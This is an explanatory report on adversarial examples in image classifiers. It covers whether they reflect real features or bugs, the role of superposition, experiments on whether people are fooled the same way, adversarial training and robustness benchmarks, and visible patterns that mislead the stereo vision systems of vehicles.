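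Later experiments give some support to the artefact view. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a truly informative feature should be useful whatever task a network is trained on. They trained networks on rebuilt images by four methods: ordinary training with labels, matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned and compared its accuracy with that obtained from normal photographs. Judged by the worst of the four results, robust features on CIFAR-10 retained 79% of the normal accuracy and non-robust features only 31%.

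This shows that the value of non-robust features depends heavily on the training task. However, it is a stricter test of whether features are "real" than the MIT group had set, and it does not contradict their finding that non-robust features predict the labels of new photographs.

The rebuilt "robust" images have fared worse. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found that a network trained on them kept 42.2% accuracy when no pixel value could change by more than 3 steps out of 255, but only 2.0% at 8 steps. An adversarially trained network kept 61.6% at 8 steps. They traced the failure to non-robust features that had reappeared, which makes sense if robust features are partly built from fragile ones, as Springer and colleagues had proposed. Filtering the data is therefore a much weaker remedy than it looked in 2019.

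The relabelling result held up when Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, getting 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with fixed swaps. They mainly wanted to measure how many adversarial examples are bugs. They trained four more copies of a CIFAR-10 network from different random starts and checked whether each successful adversarial example also changed the copies' output. If an example barely changed the copies' output, they counted it as a bug of the original network.

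The answer depended on how much each pixel value could change. With a limit of 1 step out of 255, about 64% of the successful examples had little effect on the copies. The share fell to 40% at 3 steps, 15% at 5 and 0.2% at 8. It seems that bugs are often the errors closest to a given photograph, and that an attacker allowed larger changes mostly ends up using features. Bugs are also easy to undo. In a separate test, small rotations, crops and colour shifts restored the original label for 86% of examples built to avoid transfer, but for under 5% of ordinary ones.

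The typical change to the school bus image was probably about 1.7 steps. Crawford and colleagues found both kinds in that range, though they used much smaller images, a different network and a different measure of size. Szegedy's group also searched for the smallest perturbation that would work, and that sort of search is the most likely to turn up a bug. The school bus, the most famous adversarial example, may therefore not be a good example of the feature account. Finding out would require testing that particular perturbation on other networks.

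### Too many features for the space

A more recent line of work looks for the cause in how networks store what they learn. A layer with 500 units has room for only 500 features if each is to have a direction at right angles to all the others. Networks can fit in many more by letting the directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. The price is interference. If feature i is active to the degree aᵢ and points in direction vᵢ, then a reading of feature j gives

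aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over every other feature i.

Few features are active in a normal photograph, so the unwanted sum stays small. An attacker can slightly activate many features in a combination that makes the sum large.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small artificial networks where they knew the correct answer for every possible input. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When a network had fewer dimensions for the same task, the attacks worked and closely matched the directions that the theory predicted. Transfer depended on how the networks arranged their features relative to one another, and was 5% between networks with different arrangements and 98% when correlations in the training data had led the networks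 to nearly the same one.

In image classifiers the evidence is less direct. An attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as expected from the overlaps between those classes. Across CIFAR-10 attacks, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the researchers forced ten classes through two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that these measurements concern the final layer, and that the researchers did not apply the theory to features recovered from inside the network. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

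Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In their artificial networks, more superposition meant more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced both. They could not manipulate superposition in a real image classifier, so the larger claim remains a conjecture. It offers a different reading of the relabelling experiment, in which the perturbations contain mixtures of useful features that happen to interfere with the target. The speckle on the bus might then look like noise because it consists of traces of many unrelated things whose directions overlap with "ostrich".

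### A different diagnosis of brittleness

The network's answer is still wrong under all of these accounts. The picture shows a school bus, and a system that people rely on to recognise buses has failed. The MIT experiments change the explanation for that failure. Ilyas and colleagues point out that people decide which changes to an image should not matter, and ordinary training never gives the network that standard. Training rewards correct labels, so a faint texture that predicts the label is as useful to the network as a neck or a tail.

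This makes at least some adversarial examples more like Clever Hans than they first appeared. An attacker who exploits a non-robust feature gives the network a genuine cue at the wrong moment, much as a spectator could trick the horse after working out which movement makes it stop tapping.

If many adversarial examples come from useful features, making a network more accurate can make it easier to fool, whereas greater accuracy might eliminate them if they were all bugs. Someone then has to train the network to ignore certain reliable patterns, which can make it less accurate on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered that accuracy from 95.3% to 90.8% for the MIT group's network.

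## Whether people and current models can be fooled the same way

The argument that the ostrich label shows a lack of understanding depends on the assumption that people would pass the same test. Nobody can run the 2013 attack on a person, because it requires calculating how a small change to each pixel value would shift the answer, and no one can do that for a brain. Researchers instead alter a picture to fool neural networks, then show it to people to see whether the effect transfers. This gives people an advantage, since most of the altered digits in the 2013 experiments failed to fool even a second network.

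### A sixteenth of a second

Elsayed and colleagues tested this in 2018. They computed each perturbation against ten networks at once, because an image that fools many models is more likely to fool another. They also added a layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. Pixel values could change by up to 32 steps out of 255, which is enough for a person to notice.

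Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns, and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". As a control, the researchers added the same perturbation upside down, so that the amount of noise was unchanged but it no longer lined up with the picture. The upside-down version changed the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the aligned version fooled them between 57% and 89% of the time.

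People also made more mistakes with the aligned version than with the upside-down noise. This was true of 22 of 35 participants for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the error rate rose by between 4 and 9 percentage points. It appears to use the same data, since the participant numbers match.

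In another condition, neither of the available answers was correct. Someone choosing between "cat" and "dog" might see an aeroplane that the researchers had perturbed towards "dog". In all three groups of images, people picked the targeted answer more often than chance, so the perturbation did more than make the pictures harder to see.

People with unlimited time generally weren't fooled. An early version of the paper referred to examples that fool "human" vision, but the final title is *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations, which the experiment can't distinguish. With more time, the brain can use its many feedback connections, which the ten networks lacked, and these may make people more robust. Or people may be just as vulnerable, but to different perturbations that attacks on networks without feedback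 can't find.

### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, left each picture on the screen until the participant answered. In most of their eight experiments, they told participants that a machine had given the picture a surprising label and asked them to guess that label, rather than say what the picture showed. Many of the pictures were "fooling images" from Nguyen and colleagues, a set that includes the yellow and black stripes.

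In the first experiment, people chose between the machine's label and a random one, and agreed with the machine 74% of the time. For the harder versions, the researchers mainly reported how many participants did better than chance. With 48 labels to choose from, 88% did, but a participant could beat chance while rarely agreeing with the machine.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to this way of counting. With 48 labels and 48 pictures, a person who matched the machine twice counted as agreeing with it, and so did half of those who matched it once. By this measure, blindfolded people would show 45% agreement. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels had matched the machine on even half the pictures. The critics recalculated the average agreement from the original data:

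| Pictures | Choice | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns with shapes and colours | Machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| The same patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| The same patterns | 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Television static | Eight pictures for one label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Visibly altered digits | Nine digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
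| Photographs with a small patch of noise | Two labels | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with altered surfaces | Two labels | 59.6% | 50% |

Every figure is above chance, but agreement depends heavily on which wrong answers people are offered. Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the patterns and gave people four labels for each. Agreement with the network was 49.8% when the alternatives were random, but fell to 28.5% when they shared a visible feature with the picture. Guessing would give 25%. The network had labelled one pattern, which contained a glowing orange curve, "volcano". People could rule out most random labels for it, but not "lighter", "missile" or "table lamp". The network had been over 99% confident with all 1,000 of its labels available.

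So people were mostly making sensible guesses from colour and shape. Zhou and Firestone partly answer this by pointing out that a cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A classifier has to choose a label from its list, so it can't distinguish between looking like a dog and being one. This is a good defence of the network that labelled yellow and black stripes "school bus", since it had no label for a striped pattern. It doesn't excuse the ostrich label, because AlexNet had the correct label, "school bus", on its list.

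Zhou and Firestone also doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda picture, even when forced to choose. They suspected that this might reflect the limits of eyesight and reveal little about how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight can't be the main difference, because networks also fail after changes of colour or pose that people see easily. The reply is convincing for changes people can see, but changes as faint as those in the bus picture needed a separate experiment.

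### Faint changes with no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues ran several experiments, with changes of at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps out of 255. The smallest of these limits is about the size of the typical change in the bus picture. Participants saw two versions of one photograph, which stayed on the screen until they chose between them. Just under 400 people took part in each of the three main experiments.

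In the most informative experiment, people compared two versions of a picture that had nothing to do with the question. Both might show an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials people had to choose the more cat-like picture, and in others the more truck-like one. Their answers changed with the question, so they weren't just picking the picture that looked more distorted. The other two experiments had weaker controls. In one, the perturbation might have made a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the photograph.

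Averaged over all four sizes, people chose the version that the networks favoured about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. With changes of 2 steps, they did so on 52% of trials, a small but statistically reliable effect. A network not used to compute the perturbations made the predicted choice on 85.3% of trials. Both the people and this network faced attacks transferred from other networks, so comparing them is fairer than comparing people with AlexNet, which the 2013 team attacked using its own weights.

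A figure of 52% is two percentage points above chance. The participants were also comparing two pictures, which they could do without believing that an omelette was a cat. When the researchers showed single pictures and asked for the category, people made relatively few mistakes even with changes of 16 steps.

Whatever the networks respond to in these perturbations therefore has some faint influence on human vision too. But none of these experiments made a person with time to look see a different object after an invisible change, which would be the human equivalent of labelling the school bus an ostrich. A perturbation fitted to one person's brain might do more, though it would be very hard to find. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, mention a suggestion by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte that biological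 vision may have individual weaknesses of this kind.

### Training networks to resist

The other half of the assumption is that the flaw is a lasting mark of machines. The main attempt to remove it is adversarial training. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay from 2024, describes the version that Aleksander Madry and colleagues made standard. In symbols, they look for the weights θ that achieve

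min over θ of E[ max over r of J(θ, x + r, y) ],

where no entry of the perturbation r may be larger than ε. J is the loss, as before, and E is the average over the training photographs. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, to find the allowed change that makes the loss as high as possible. The outer minimum is the defender's, to choose weights that keep the loss low even after the worst change.

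Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Madry's group approximates the solution by changing the pixel values slightly in the direction that increases the loss, pulling back any that have changed by more than ε, and repeating this several times. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered photographs, and the attack starts again on the new weights. The fast method of 2014 took only one step, so it often missed the worst change.

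The network now has to label a whole neighbourhood of images around each photograph correctly. That takes a larger network, and usually costs some accuracy on ordinary photographs. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured this cost for 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests every model with the same set of four attacks. These were the most robust models in July 2026:

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
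|---|---|---|
| Largest change to a pixel value | 8 of 255 | 4 of 255 |
| Accuracy under attack | 75.3% | 62.1% |
| Same model on ordinary photographs | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| Best ordinary accuracy of any model | 99.5% | 91.0% |

Both robust models date from 2024, the latest year with entries. The order at the top is not quite settled, because *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different model, by Bartoldson and colleagues, first on CIFAR-10.

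On both collections, the attacks overturn about a fifth of the answers the model would otherwise get right. For AlexNet the share was probably close to 100%, with smaller changes. Neural networks can therefore be made less vulnerable, though a failure rate of one in five is still very high for changes this faint. Part of the gap in accuracy on unaltered images comes from comparing different designs. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

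The scores also hold only for attacks within the stated limit. The network's training did not cover attacks that change pixels by more than 4 steps or rotate the bus.

### Do robust networks see what people see?

If adversarial training makes a network ignore patterns people can't see, attacks on it should have to change something people can see. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo that supports this. They computed perturbations against adversarially trained classifiers and showed people the altered images for up to 0.8 seconds. The perturbations changed what people reported seeing, while random ones of the same size did not.

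These changes were much larger than the one to the bus. The limit was a length of 30 for images 224 pixels wide and high. This is a distortion of about 0.077, or 20 steps out of 255, roughly twelve times the average in the 2013 figure. The limit is still well below the typical length of the difference between two unrelated ImageNet photographs, which is about 130.

Reznik and colleagues tested the resemblance more severely in November 2026. They took four highly robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed. One classifier might label a picture "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit, and ten of them judged each picture.

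Each classifier matched people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time. The classifiers' scores are weaker evidence against them than they seem, because exactly one of the two classifiers had to match each choice, which fixed the average over all four at 50%. But a classifier that shared people's categories would have scored well above 50%, and none did.

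Results from 17 other robust classifiers avoid this difficulty because those classifiers were not used to make the pictures. On average they agreed with an individual participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher robustness scores did not agree with participants more often. This is compatible with Gaziv's result, because adversarial training controls a network's answers only close to ordinary photographs, and the generated pictures were further away.

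### Image-and-text models

The classifiers in these tests all choose from a fixed list of labels. Models that discuss pictures in words learn from different data and do a different job, so the ImageNet score of 62.1% can't replace testing them directly. Attackers may also lack access to the model, since many leading chatbots have private weights. An outsider would usually have to compute the change to the picture using another model and hope that it also works on the chatbot.

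### Patterns in the street

Visible patterns are a more practical way to mislead a machine in the physical world. Zhou and Firestone point out that a small rotation or rescaling usually undoes an invisible perturbation, so it would seldom work on a moving car's camera. Visible perturbations can be much more robust. Zhou and Firestone mention a colourful sticker that makes networks label a banana "toaster", and note that the sticker itself looks quite like a toaster.

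In September 2026, the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* described a different weakness, in systems that judge distance with two cameras. These systems find the same point in both images and calculate its distance from how far it shifts between them. When they view a row of identical stripes, they can match one stripe with its neighbour and get the distance wrong. Sara Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and a self-driving system misjudged part of it as close enough to trigger braking.

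The system can misjudge how far away the vehicle is even when it identifies it correctly. Rampazzi stresses that this can happen without an attacker, because a striped fence can have the same effect. The team found the weakness in conventional matching algorithms as well as in AI models, so it isn't peculiar to neural networks. Repeating patterns are ambiguous to human eyes too, which is how Magic Eye pictures make a flat page appear to have depth.
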